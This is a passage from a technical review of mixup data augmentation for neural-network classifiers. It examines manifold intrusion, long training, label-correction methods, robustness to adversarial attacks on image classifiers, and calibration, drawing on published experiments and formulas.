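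With ε = 0.1, the formula gives that probability as 0.14 at α = 1, 0.54 at α = 32 and 0.64 at α = 128. A two-layer network that Chidambaram and colleagues trained on the three points gave 0.156, 0.603 and 0.650. The network therefore classified the B correctly at α = 1 but misclassified it at the two larger settings.

The failure depends on limiting how sharply the classifier can change. As ε shrinks to zero, the chance that a blend of the outer pair lands within ε of 1 also shrinks to zero, but the chance of pairing the B point with itself stays at 1/9. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if the classifier may be discontinuous, minimising the mixup loss fits every example in any finite dataset, for any continuous distribution of mixing weights. This guarantee relies entirely on examples paired with themselves, and each such pair has a probability of only 1/m² in a dataset of m examples.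 That probability is 1/100 for ten points of alternating classes on a line, a dataset that mixup failed to fit even at α = 1. Ordinary training also left some errors on that dataset, so the network's small size may be part of the cause.

For a classifier that is continuous at the training examples, a further condition is sufficient. No example x may lie on the line between some example u and an example v from a different class than x:

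x ≠ λu + (1 − λ)v

The paper states this condition for every λ above 0, but it must exclude λ = 1, because x always equals 1·x. If the condition holds and the dataset is finite, with every example equally likely, the classifier with the lowest mixup loss gives each training example its correct label with probability 1. Data with many dimensions usually meet the condition, because three examples rarely fall exactly on one line.

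The same analysis also includes cases where mixup places the boundary better than ordinary training does. On the "two moons" dataset, with the crescents well separated, ordinary training produced an almost straight boundary, while mixup produced one that curved with the crescents, both at α = 1 and at α = 1,024. With the crescents closer together, ordinary training also captured more of the curve.

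### Long training

Even when a network can fit the real examples, wrong labels on blended ones may harm it later in training. In *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 without cropping or flipping the images. With mixup, test error followed a U-shaped curve, rising from about 200 passes through the data up to 1,600. Ordinary training showed no such rise, although mixup still had lower test error for the first 400 passes.

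The same pattern appeared in a 34-layer network trained for 1,600 passes on CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer network trained for 1,000 passes on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. But on the full SVHN dataset, ordinary training got worse too. When Liu and colleagues added cropping and flipping, they used only a tenth of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained for up to 7,000 passes, and the decline began much later. Their results therefore don't show harm from training for a few hundred passes on a full dataset with the usual augmentation.

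Their explanation is label noise. Let fⱼ(x) be the true probability of class j at input x. For a blend x̃ of x₁ and x₂, they derive a lower bound on the chance that mixup's label is wrong:

P(wrong label) ≥ ½ maxⱼ |fⱼ(x̃) − [λfⱼ(x₁) + (1 − λ)fⱼ(x₂)]|

The quantity inside the bars is the gap between the true probability and the straight-line average. In the three-point example, the gap is 1, so the bound is one half, even though the label there is always wrong.

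The bound assumes that every blend has a true label, whereas Guo and colleagues define labels only on the manifold. A "wrong label" has a clear meaning for a blend that looks like a real 8, but not for overlaid images of a cat and a dog, where calling the label "noise" is largely a convention.

Networks trained on partly wrong labels tend to learn the consistent patterns first and memorise the errors later. Liu and colleagues analysed this for a regression model trained by gradient descent. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, its correct value is 1, and label noise moves the best-fitting value to 1.3. The parameter's error falls until it reaches 1, then rises as it continues to 1.3. If the noise had moved the best-fitting value to 0.7, the error would have fallen throughout. Their theorem shows only that an upper bound on the test error falls and then rises, but in a simulation with 20 training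 examples the error itself did so too. The rise came earlier when every blend was half and half. Mixup still beat ordinary training in that simulation.

If this explanation is right, stopping mixup in time should prevent the decline. Liu and colleagues switched to ordinary training partway through on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a well-timed switch did prevent it. Switching too early lost some of the benefit, and switching too late did not undo the damage. Zou and colleagues likewise found that networks were more accurate when mixup stopped three quarters of the way through training. Their theory is that early mixing helps the network pick up rare features. Label noise would explain why late mixing hurts, so both explanations may be right.

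Neither experiment isolates the effect of label noise, though, because when mixing stops, the network also goes back to training on unblended images like those in the test. Over-training wasn't purely harmful, since the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with heavy Gaussian noise kept rising while their accuracy on clean images fell.

### Restricting the mixing weight

AdaMixUp, the remedy Guo and colleagues proposed, learns which mixing weights are safe for each pair of images. One extra network takes the pair and outputs an interval, from which the algorithm draws the weight uniformly. A second network, the intrusion discriminator, learns to distinguish real training images from blends. The interval network learns to choose weights whose blends the discriminator can distinguish from real images, since those blends haven't landed among the real ones. The classifier trains on these blends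 and, unlike in standard mixup, on the unmixed images as well.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, error (%) | Mixup, error (%) | AdaMixUp, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Fashion (clothing images) | 7.37 | 6.92 | 6.21 |
| SVHN | 4.50 | 3.80 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53 | 4.24 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6 | 21.14 | 20.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% of training images | 7.68 | 7.88 | 6.85 |
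| CIFAR-100, 20% of training images | 28.47 | 29.39 | 26.72 |
| ImageNet, 100×100-pixel crops | 53.00 | 54.89 | 49.17 |

Mixup at its default strength did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets, though on MNIST the difference was only five images in 10,000. AdaMixUp had the lowest error on all eight. It is less clear that avoiding intrusion was the reason. Without the discriminator, its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.83%, so more than half of its advantage over mixup remained, perhaps because of the unmixed images.

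On CIFAR-100, removing the discriminator raised the error to 24.75%, much worse than mixup. The cause could be too little mixing rather than misplaced boundaries. Without a discriminator, the interval network can lower the loss by setting the mixing weights close to 0 or 1, which would bring the error close to the 25.6% of ordinary training.

Blending more images reduced the error slightly further, to 3.21% on CIFAR-10 with four images, whereas Zhang, Cisse and their co-workers had found no gain from blending more than two. The learned weights gave the extra images little influence. In blends of three CIFAR-10 images, the third had a share of only about 2% to 6% on average.

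Another approach is to limit mixing between distant examples. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes this, and others have done it to improve calibration. A short line between neighbours is less likely to cross another class. But random partners worked better than near neighbours on CIFAR-10, so a strict limit could remove much of mixup's benefit along with the conflicts.

### Correcting the labels

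Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *GenLabel*, keep every blend and change its label. They first estimate a density p_c(x) for each class c, which describes how likely that class is to produce the input x. They then mix the inputs as usual and give class c the label weight

p_c(x̃) / Σ_k p_k(x̃)

If the classes are equally common and the densities are correct, this is the true probability of each class at the blend. In the three-point example, if the density estimate places a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each point, the blend at 1 gets a label of 0.88 B and 0.12 A, whereas mixup labeled it entirely A. With a standard deviation of 1, B's share drops to 0.62.

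Because the new label depends heavily on the density estimate, Sohn and colleagues allow a weighted average of that label and mixup's own. Where densities are hard to estimate from the raw inputs, they use the hidden features of a network already trained in the ordinary way. The quality of those features then limits the quality of the corrected labels.

The strongest evidence that intrusion lowers accuracy comes from small tabular datasets. Sohn and colleagues tested 38 datasets from the public OpenML collection, each with more than two classes and at most 20 features. They counted a blend as intruding if its nearest real example belonged to neither of the two mixed classes. Training without those blends raised accuracy by more than 1% on 24 datasets and changed it by no more than 1% on the other 14. Little else changed, so this comparison is more convincing than one between mixup and a method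 with several new parts.

Sohn and colleagues also found a problem with blends that don't intrude. Between two compact classes, the true probability often stays near 1 for some distance, drops quickly in the middle and then levels off near 0. They replaced the linear label weight λ by

ρ = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(λ − ½)/σ²))

where a smaller σ gives a steeper drop. At σ = 0.5, a blend with λ = 0.7 gets a label weight of 0.83. After removing intruding blends from 160 OpenML datasets, they trained logistic regression with both kinds of label. The curved labels gave higher accuracy on 87 datasets, the same on 23 and lower on 50.

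Mixup can still place the boundary correctly when some of its labels are wrong. For two Gaussian clouds, the linear labels are wrong at most points, but Oh and Yun proved that the average mixup loss is still lowest in the best direction. The errors on the two sides of the midpoint cancel in this symmetric case, but they may not cancel with three classes or with clouds of different shapes.

Sohn and colleagues report that GenLabel improved accuracy and resistance to adversarial attacks in tests on 109 low-dimensional datasets. This result is useful for tabular data but may not carry over to high-dimensional data, because a line between two examples is much more likely to cross a third class in a space with 20 dimensions than in one with thousands.

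### Collisions between photographs

If data were independent random points in a space with very many dimensions, the midpoint of two points would be about 0.87 times as far from a third as the points usually are from each other, and collisions would be extremely rare. Real images have more structure than this, so Chidambaram and colleagues measured the distances. From a fifth of each dataset, they drew as many blends as one training pass uses, nearly all of them even mixes of two images, and looked for the closest image from a third class. The smallest distance was 11.4 on MNIST, 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 on CIFAR-100. A conflict is unavoidable only if the two points are too close for the network to change its output enough between them, and they judged these distances far too large for that.

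They also trained an 18-layer network on all three datasets at α = 1,024. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the unmixed training images was within 1% of that from ordinary training, although by their calculation mixup shows the network only about one unmixed image per pass. This is strong evidence against the claim that intrusion makes such networks underfit, but weaker evidence about test accuracy. It also doesn't cover ImageNet, where Zhang, Cisse and their co-workers found that blending images evenly raised the error on training images. The distance search ignored images from the two mixed classes, and distance in pixels can miss similarities that matter to a classifier.

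AdaMixUp's discriminator provides a check for intrusion that doesn't rely on pixel distance. The learned mixing weights averaged about 0.5 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An even blend like this can turn a 1 and a 5 into an 8, yet the discriminator was almost perfect at distinguishing blends from real images on all three datasets. It shares all but its final layer with the classifier, so the classifier's features were enough to separate blends from real images. The interval network may have produced unusual weights for a few pairs, which the averages wouldn't show, but the discriminator's accuracy is hard to reconcile with frequent intrusion.

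Intrusion therefore seems to be rare on standard image datasets, and these experiments don't show that it lowers accuracy there. Mixup's worse results on the reduced CIFAR sets and on small ImageNet crops may simply mean that the mixing was too strong for the size of the network. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' test of network width on CIFAR-100, in which AdaMixUp's error kept falling as they widened the network, while ordinary training gained nothing beyond half the full width.

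## Whether mixing protects against adversarial attacks

Adversarial attacks test the decision boundary more severely than ordinary test images do, because they search near each image for points where the prediction is wrong. If mixup reduces the slope of a network's score around each example, as the Taylor expansion of its loss suggests, an attacker should have to change the image more to cause an error. Zhang, Deng and colleagues formalized this idea as a theorem.

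### What the theorem guarantees

The simplest case is logistic regression, where the score is f(x) = θ·x and the boundary is the flat surface on which the score is zero. Suppose an attacker may move each input by a distance of at most η. The most damaging move is straight towards the boundary, which changes the score by η‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. To second order, the loss after the attack is

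ℓ_adv(η) ≈ ℓ + η |p − y| ‖θ‖ + ½ η² p(1 − p) ‖θ‖²

Here p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is the label, 0 or 1. The terms that mixup adds to the ordinary loss contain the same two factors, |p − y| and p(1 − p). If the data are centred at zero and the model classifies example i correctly, the first mixup term for that example is

E[1 − λ] · |pᵢ − yᵢ| · |θ·xᵢ|

The first mixup term equals the first-order attack term when η = E[1 − λ] · |θ·xᵢ| / ‖θ‖. For that η, the second mixup term is at least as large as the second-order attack term. The approximate mixup loss is therefore an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss, so training that lowers the first also limits the second.

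The theorem states the protected radius as

ηᵢ = E[1 − λ] · Rᵢ · c√d

where d is the number of input dimensions, c√d is a length that no training input falls below, and Rᵢ is the absolute cosine of the angle between θ and xᵢ. A single radius that holds for every example uses the smallest Rᵢ. The bound also covers attacks that limit the change to each pixel, because changing d pixels by at most ε moves the image a distance of at most ε√d.

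The distance from xᵢ to the boundary is |θ·xᵢ| / ‖θ‖, so the protected radius is at most a third of that distance at α = 1 and a seventh at α = 0.2. An example close to the boundary therefore gets almost no protection, and the theorem doesn't show that mixup will move the boundary away from it.

A single example nearly perpendicular to the weights can make the common radius tiny. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the smallest angle term in a small ReLU network trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions, using the gradient of the score in place of θ. It was 0.0000227 before training and 0.0611 afterwards. At α = 1, the value after training gives a radius of 2% of the length of the shortest input. Several points had angle terms above 0.8, so the common radius understates their protection.

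Photographs have far more dimensions. A CIFAR image has 3,072, and two random directions in a space of that size have a cosine of about 0.018. If the angle term were that small and a typical centred pixel had a size of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the theorem at α = 1 would protect against changes of about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255, whereas attacks on CIFAR usually allow changes of 8 levels. The theorem may therefore guarantee very little, although trained weights should line up with the data better than random ones.

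Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim only that mixup can help against small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step, and they leave iterated attacks to future work. But single-step attacks aren't necessarily smaller, since researchers usually give both kinds the same size limit ε. A better reason for the restriction is that the bound contains only the slope at the original example. A single-step attack uses that slope too, but an iterated attack recomputes it after every step, and a deep network's slope can change considerably within the permitted distance.

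### One step and ten steps on ImageNet

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had already tested both kinds of attack when they introduced mixup. They trained three 101-layer networks on ImageNet, two in the ordinary way and one with mixup. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels. In the white-box tests, they computed the attack from the network under test. In the transferred tests, they computed it from the first ordinary network and applied it to the other two. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is missing from the five most probable.

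| Attack | Ordinary, top-1 error (%) | Mixup, top-1 error (%) | Ordinary, top-5 error (%) | Mixup, top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, one step | 90.7 | 75.2 | 63.1 | 49.1 |
| White-box, ten steps | 99.9 | 99.6 | 93.4 | 95.8 |
| Transferred, one step | 57.0 | 46.0 | 24.8 | 17.4 |
| Transferred, ten steps | 57.3 | 40.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" describes the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust than the ordinary network to the one-step white-box attack. That figure is the ratio of their accuracies, 24.8% and 9.3%. The ratio of their errors is only 1.2, and the mixup network still misclassified three in four images. With ten steps, its accuracy fell to 0.4%, and its top-5 error was higher than the ordinary network's.

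The benefit against transferred attacks is more lasting but harder to interpret. The attack came from an ordinary network, which the second ordinary network probably resembled more than the mixup network did. An attack can fail to transfer because the target is different, even if the target is no harder to fool. The ten-step white-box result proves that damaging changes of the same size existed for nearly every image. Mixup may still be useful against an attacker who has no access to the network and has to build the attack on an ordinary one.

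### Mixup with adversarial training

The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images during training and teaches the network to give them their original labels. It works against iterated attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images. Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, tried to recover that accuracy with mixup. At each training step, their method computes the mixup loss on a clean batch. It then attacks the same images with seven steps of PGD, mixes the attacked images with one another, and computes a second mixup loss. It updates the network with the average of the two losses, so clean and attacked images count equally, as in their ordinary adversarial training.

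These are their error rates for a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10, where the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels:

| Training method | No attack (%) | One step (%) | 7 steps (%) | 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.43 | 56.92 | 99.83 | 100.0 |
| Mixup | 3.25 | 32.63 | 92.75 | 99.27 |
| Manifold Mixup | 3.15 | 38.41 | 89.77 | 98.34 |
| Adversarial | 12.32 | 41.87 | 50.97 | 54.87 |
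| Adversarial with mixup | 6.45 | 33.83 | 49.88 | 54.89 |
| Adversarial with Manifold Mixup | 6.48 | 35.18 | 50.08 | 55.18 |

Mixup has a lower error than adversarial training under the one-step attack (33% compared with 42%). Under a 20-step attack, the mixup network misclassifies almost every input, while the adversarially trained network has an error of 55%. This is the clearest evidence that one-step results can't establish robustness and can even rank the methods in the wrong order.

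Mixup is more useful when added to adversarial training. In a wide network, it nearly halved the error on clean images and left the error under a 20-step attack unchanged. The gain was smaller in an 18-layer network, where clean error fell from 14.12% to 10.12% and 20-step error went from 61.00% to 61.62%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the wide network's clean error fell from 6.14% to 3.47%, but its 20-step error rose from 53.47% to 58.40%. Manifold Mixup avoided that increase, with a 20-step error of 52.79%.

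Lamb and colleagues also extended the upper bound to this method. The approximate loss on mixed attacked images is an upper bound on the loss under the original attack combined with a further small attack, whose size again depends on an angle term. This suggests that mixup shouldn't weaken adversarial training and might strengthen it. In most of their tests, mixup didn't weaken it, though the SVHN network was an exception. Mixup gave no consistent gain under strong attack.

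Where the combined method resisted attacks better than adversarial training, the main reason seems to be its higher accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer network, its error was 3.5 points lower than adversarial training's when each pixel could change by 1 level, close to the 4-point gap on clean images. When each pixel could change by 10 levels, its error was 3.8 points higher.

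Lamb and colleagues explain the recovered accuracy partly by citing work suggesting that adversarial training needs more data, which mixing in effect supplies. They also suggest that adversarial training makes a network's features keep too much detail about individual images. To check this, they froze the features of trained networks and trained a small classifier on them to fit 10,000 random labels, which is easier if the features retain such detail. The classifier fitted 92% of the labels with features from ordinary training, 97% with adversarial training and 71% with adversarial training plus Manifold Mixup. These results are consistent with the second explanation but don't show that the extra detail causes the errors.

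Some defences only appear to work because they make the gradient less useful to the attacker. Lamb and colleagues checked for this in three ways. Attacks transferred from other networks were always weaker than white-box attacks, and a large enough change to the pixels fooled the network every time. They also ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, with pixel changes limited to 5 levels. The combined method's error rose from 41.29% at five steps to 45.56% at 1,000, while adversarial training's rose only from 42.35% to 43.83%. The combined method therefore does protect the network, but slightly less than a short attack suggests.

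Lamb and colleagues did not use the stronger AutoAttack. This hardly matters for mixup alone, because its error is already above 99%. It matters more for the combined method, which is claimed to leave robustness unchanged, because the differences are only a few percentage points.

### Mixing at test time

A network trained with mixup normally receives unmixed images at test time. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, proposed mixing those as well. Their method blends the input with a clean image, classifies the blend, repeats this with new partners, and averages the predictions. If x = x₀ + δ is an attacked image and s is the partner, the blend is

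λx + (1 − λ)s = λx₀ + (1 − λ)s + λδ

Blending multiplies the attacker's change δ by λ and leaves it in a different image from the one it was computed for. With λ = 0.6, a change of 8 brightness levels becomes 4.8. The correct class can still score highest because a mixup-trained network should respond roughly linearly to blending. If the partners come equally from the nine CIFAR-10 classes the network did not predict, a clean image should ideally score 0.6 for its own class and about 0.04 for each of the others.

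A second version draws the partner from the predicted class. Blending should then leave the prediction for a clean image almost unchanged, so a large change in confidence suggests an attack. A combined version applies this test first and mixes in partners from other classes only when it detects an attack.

Pang and colleagues tested a 50-layer network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaging over 30 blends for each. They first used an "oblivious" attacker, who knows the network but not that its inputs will be blended. Under 200 steps of PGD, the mixup network's accuracy was 3.1% without blending. Blending in images from other classes raised it to 18.3%, and the combined version raised it to 30.7%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8% to 83.9% and 82.9%, respectively. Random cropping and resizing did nearly as well as the combined version, with 28.3% under attack and 83.3% on clean images.

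The linear response seems to matter, because mixing other classes into the inputs of an ordinary network gave an accuracy of only 6.1% under the same attack. But even without blending at test time, a network trained with Lamb and colleagues' method did better than all the mixup-only versions, with 42.5% accuracy under attack and 89.7% on clean images. Adding the blending raised accuracy under attack to 63.3% and lowered accuracy on clean images to 84.2%.

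Those gains depend on the attacker not knowing about the blending. An attacker who does know can compute the attack on many random blends and average the results, so that the change works whichever partner the defence draws. Pang and colleagues tried this kind of adaptive attack and reported that the blending still helped. But Tramèr and co-workers reported in 2020 that they broke the defence with a better-adapted attack, so results against attackers unaware of the blending are not good evidence of protection against a determined attacker.

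### CutMix and the saliency-guided methods

Saliency-guided methods try to keep the important parts of both images. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) claimed large gains in adversarial robustness over earlier mixing methods. Most of its evidence comes from FGSM, the one-step attack, with pixel changes limited to 8 levels on CIFAR-100 and 4 on Tiny-ImageNet (64×64-pixel images in 200 classes).

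| Training method | CIFAR-100, wide 28-layer network: FGSM error (%) | CIFAR-100, 18-layer network: FGSM error (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, 18-layer network: FGSM error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.92 | 88.89 | 91.85 |
| Mixup | 56.60 | 70.09 | 88.68 |
| Manifold Mixup | 60.70 | 73.09 | 89.25 |
| CutMix | 79.34 | 86.38 | 87.19 |
| Puzzle Mix | 63.71 | 79.47 | 92.52 |
| Puzzle Mix with attacked images | 47.18 | 57.11 | 82.07 |

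Standard Puzzle Mix did worse than plain mixup in all three tests, although it had the lowest error on clean images among the methods trained without attacked images. The gains in robustness come from a variant that also trains on attacked images, perturbing each image with probability 0.1. This adds no computation, because the method already computes the gradient for its saliency map. Comparing this variant with the other mixing methods is hardly fair, since Kim and colleagues trained none of those on attacked images. The variant also gave only slight protection against a stronger attack, as the wide network's error on CIFAR-100 was 90.18% under seven steps of PGD.

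Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020), in *SaliencyMix*, attacked 50-layer ImageNet networks with FGSM. Accuracy under attack was 8.2% with ordinary training, 24.4% with mixup, 31.0% with CutMix and 32.96% with SaliencyMix. CutMix pastes a randomly chosen patch, whereas SaliencyMix pastes one from around the most salient point. Random patches therefore gave most of the gain over ordinary training.

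CutMix looks helpful in that test, but it raised the FGSM error by 15 points on the wide CIFAR-100 network. The datasets, networks and training schedules differed, and one-step results evidently depend on them. Uddin and colleagues report no results for iterated attacks, so SaliencyMix's two-point lead over CutMix is weak evidence of robustness.

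## The case that mixing improves calibration

Confidence matters even when nobody is attacking a classifier, because people and programs use it to decide what to do next. Some image classifiers, for instance, can stop partway through the network and answer early if their confidence is high. If such a classifier is overconfident, it stops too soon and returns wrong answers that further computation might have corrected. *ADC-RANet* (2026) uses mixup to reduce this overconfidence because mixup adds no computation at test time and requires no separate calibration step.

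Mixup is now commonly believed to improve calibration. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) describes the association as consistent, though *SAMix* (2025) cites later work in which mixup sometimes made calibration worse. The original evidence comes from Thulasidasan and colleagues, who suspected that one-hot labels cause overconfidence. Mixed labels discourage extreme confidence on blended images, and they asked whether training on these labels would also make confidence match accuracy on unmixed images.

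### Experiments on photographs

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a 16-layer VGG network on STL-10, a ten-class set of photographs, and an 18-layer residual network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. They trained both the VGG network and a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each run lasted 200 passes through the data, and they generally measured calibration at the pass with the best validation accuracy. With ordinary training on CIFAR-100, the VGG network began underconfident and ended overconfident, because its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off. The mixup network's confidence stayed much closer to its accuracy.

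"On Mixup Training" compared mixup with two other methods that discourage extreme confidence during training: label smoothing and an entropy penalty, which is an extra loss term that grows as the predicted probabilities become more concentrated on one class. All three generally improved calibration, and mixup usually improved it most. The comparison left out temperature scaling, the standard fix, which the researchers expected to calibrate the networks well, so the results don't show that mixup is better than temperature scaling.

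ECE was lowest with α between 0.2 and 0.4. Smaller values gave results close to ordinary training, while larger ones made the networks underconfident and raised the ECE again. The overconfidence error kept falling as α rose because it does not count underconfidence, so choosing α by that measure alone would lead to mixing too strongly.

Most of these results appear only in charts, but there are exact figures for an 18-layer residual network:

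| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.12 | 0.023 | 78.28 | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100 | 96.16 | 0.019 | 79.57 | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04 | 0.100 | 79.54 | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.1 | 95.51 | 0.089 | 79.08 | 0.066 |
| Entropy penalty | 95.55 | 0.046 | 78.47 | 0.6 |

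The last figure is probably a misprint, since it would mean that a network with 78% accuracy had an average confidence of roughly 18%.

Mixup's advantage in ECE over ordinary training is small here. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.004, which could easily be chance. On CIFAR-100 it is 0.014, but elsewhere Thulasidasan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.047 for what seems to be the same mixup network, with the same accuracy, which would reduce the advantage to 0.002. The harm from strong mixing is much clearer. At α = 1, the usual setting for CIFAR, the ECE on CIFAR-10 is more than four times that of ordinary training. An underconfident network with 96% accuracy and an ECE of 0.1 has an average confidence of about 86%.

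Label smoothing also did worse than ordinary training in this table, probably for the same reason. At a strength of 0.1, it trains the network towards 90% confidence, but the CIFAR-10 network was right 95.5% of the time.

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested mixup on ImageNet with a 50-layer ResNet and a larger network, ResNeXt-101. Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on ResNeXt-101 but not on the ResNet. Its accuracy was about 0.4% higher than that of the other methods. The ResNeXt-101 result suggests that mixup can still help with more than a million training images, where one would expect less overfitting to one-hot labels.

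Very long training didn't undo mixup's calibration benefit. Over 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ordinary training drove the training loss to zero. With mixup, the loss stayed well above zero and calibration error showed no upward trend. Liu and colleagues found that test error can rise during very long mixup training, so accuracy and calibration may respond differently to extra training.

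Mixing hidden features gave less consistent results. After 200 passes on CIFAR-100, Manifold Mixup had an ECE of 0.22 with 18 layers and 0.187 with 34, compared with 0.047 and 0.03 for ordinary mixup. After 2,000 passes, Manifold Mixup's ECE fell to 0.06 and 0.03. On CIFAR-10, the longer training lowered the 34-layer network's ECE from 0.04 to 0.007 but raised the 18-layer network's from 0.047 to 0.077.

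### Blended images with one-hot labels

Mixup supplies a nearly endless stream of new images, which makes memorising hard, but this variety alone does not explain the improvement in calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by blending the images as usual but giving each blend the whole label of the image with the larger share. Calibration did not improve as much as with full mixup on any of the several datasets and networks they used.

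This ablation is the best evidence that the mixed labels matter. It also fits the accuracy results of Zhang, Cisse and their co-workers, who found that mixing only the inputs lost most of mixup's gain. The blended images may also matter, since label smoothing, which softens labels without blending images, generally calibrated the networks less well than mixup did.

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, calculated how much label smoothing mixup contains. Take the image with the larger share as the first of each pair, so that its weight lies between ½ and 1, and call the average weight θ̄. Averaged over all partners, the mixed label of an example with label y is

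ỹ = θ̄y + (1 − θ̄)ȳ

where ȳ is the average label in the training set. At α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75. With ten equally common classes, the correct class then gets 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775, and each of the others gets 0.025. At α = 0.2, θ̄ is 0.90 and the correct class gets 0.91. The stronger setting therefore gives a target far below the 96% accuracy that these networks reach on CIFAR-10, which helps to explain why it makes them underconfident.

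Mixup also pulls each input towards the average image by the same factor, which label smoothing does not do. Training pairs the softened label with this shrunken image, but a test image lies farther from the average. Carratino and colleagues therefore shrink the test image in the same way before classifying it, then undo the shrinking of the output. With balanced classes, the second step amounts to dividing the logits by θ̄, which raises confidence. This step needs no held-out data, because α determines θ̄.

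In a test on ImageNet with a 50-layer network, the correction raised the ECE from 0.024 to 0.029 at α = 0.25 but lowered it from 0.071 to 0.028 at α = 0.5. Most of the error at α = 0.5 thus seems to be underconfidence that depends predictably on α, at least for test images like those in training. The correction made calibration worse on corrupted images.

### Text, unfamiliar classes and noise

Words can't be meaningfully averaged, so Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. They trained a small convolutional network on two datasets of film reviews (MR and IMDB) and one of questions sorted by topic (TREC). Mixup reduced calibration error and overconfidence error on all three. They deliberately chose a simple network and did not test the stronger language models available at the time, so the result shows only that the benefit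 isn't limited to images.

They also tested whether mixup lowers confidence on inputs that belong to none of the training classes. They trained a VGG network on STL-10 and gave it ImageNet photographs of unfamiliar classes, then images of Gaussian noise. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Here, that is the chance that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%.

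| Method | Unfamiliar classes, AUROC (%) | Gaussian noise, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.57 | 73.28 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 | 83.28 | 95.93 |
| Ordinary training with temperature scaling | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Dropout at test time, averaged over 10 runs | 78.93 | 70.57 |

The gain is large on noise but under three points on unfamiliar classes, which a deployed classifier is more likely to encounter. In Yun and colleagues' own test, mixup instead reduced the score to chance level. The drop with temperature scaling is surprisingly large, because although dividing all the logits by one number can change how images rank by confidence, a moderate temperature usually preserves most of that ranking.

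In another test, Thulasidasan and colleagues perturbed STL-10 images by increasing amounts in random directions. The ordinary network's confidence fell at first, then rose again as the images became unrecognisable. The mixup network's confidence fell gradually, along with its accuracy. At the largest perturbation, the mixup network still classified about 25% of the images correctly, while the ordinary network's accuracy had fallen to the 10% expected from guessing.

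### A model in which mixup shrinks the weights

These experiments show that mixup lowers confidence, which helps only if confidence was too high. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, studied when this is the case. They used a model simple enough to solve exactly in the limit of large datasets. It has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, which form Gaussian clouds in p dimensions centred at θ and −θ. Each cloud has a variance of 1 in every direction. The classifier's weights are an average over the n training examples:

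θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

It assigns class 1 the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−2 θ̂·x))

If θ̂ were equal to θ, these probabilities would be exactly right. But each of the p weights has an estimation error with variance 1/n, and together these errors add about p/n to the squared length of θ̂. The extra length makes the scores too extreme. Among all inputs with the same score θ̂·x, the true probability of class 1 is approximately

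1 / (1 + exp(−2r θ̂·x)), where r = ‖θ‖² / (‖θ‖² + p/n)

Multiplying the classifier's weights by r therefore calibrates it. When there are few parameters and many examples, r is close to 1 and the weights need almost no correction, but r can be much smaller when there are as many parameters as examples.

Mixup replaces xᵢ and yᵢ by their blended versions before taking the average. For a fixed mixing weight λ, the new average over all pairs is

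[λ² + (1 − λ)²] θ̂ + 2λ(1 − λ) x̄ȳ

where x̄ and ȳ are the average input and the average label. If the classes are balanced, ȳ is zero and the second term disappears. When λ is uniform between 0 and 1, the bracket averages 2/3, so mixup shrinks the weights to two thirds of their length. A score of 2, which gives a confidence of 0.982, becomes 1.33, which gives 0.935.

Whether this is a correction depends on r. Suppose ‖θ‖² = 2 and consider inputs for which the ordinary classifier has a confidence of 0.982:

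| Parameters per example (p/n) | r | True probability | Ordinary confidence | Mixup confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 0.935 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.935 | 0.982 | 0.935 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.935 |

Mixup removes about half of the error in confidence when the model has two parameters per example, and gives exactly the right confidence when it has one. At roughly one parameter for every two examples, mixup and the ordinary classifier are about equally wrong on these inputs. At one parameter for every ten examples, the ordinary classifier is already almost right, and mixup makes it underconfident.

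A smaller α shrinks the weights less. The general factor is (α + 1)/(2α + 1), which is 0.86 at α = 0.2 and never falls below one half. With α = 0.2, the confidence in the last row of the table would be 0.969, a much smaller overshoot.

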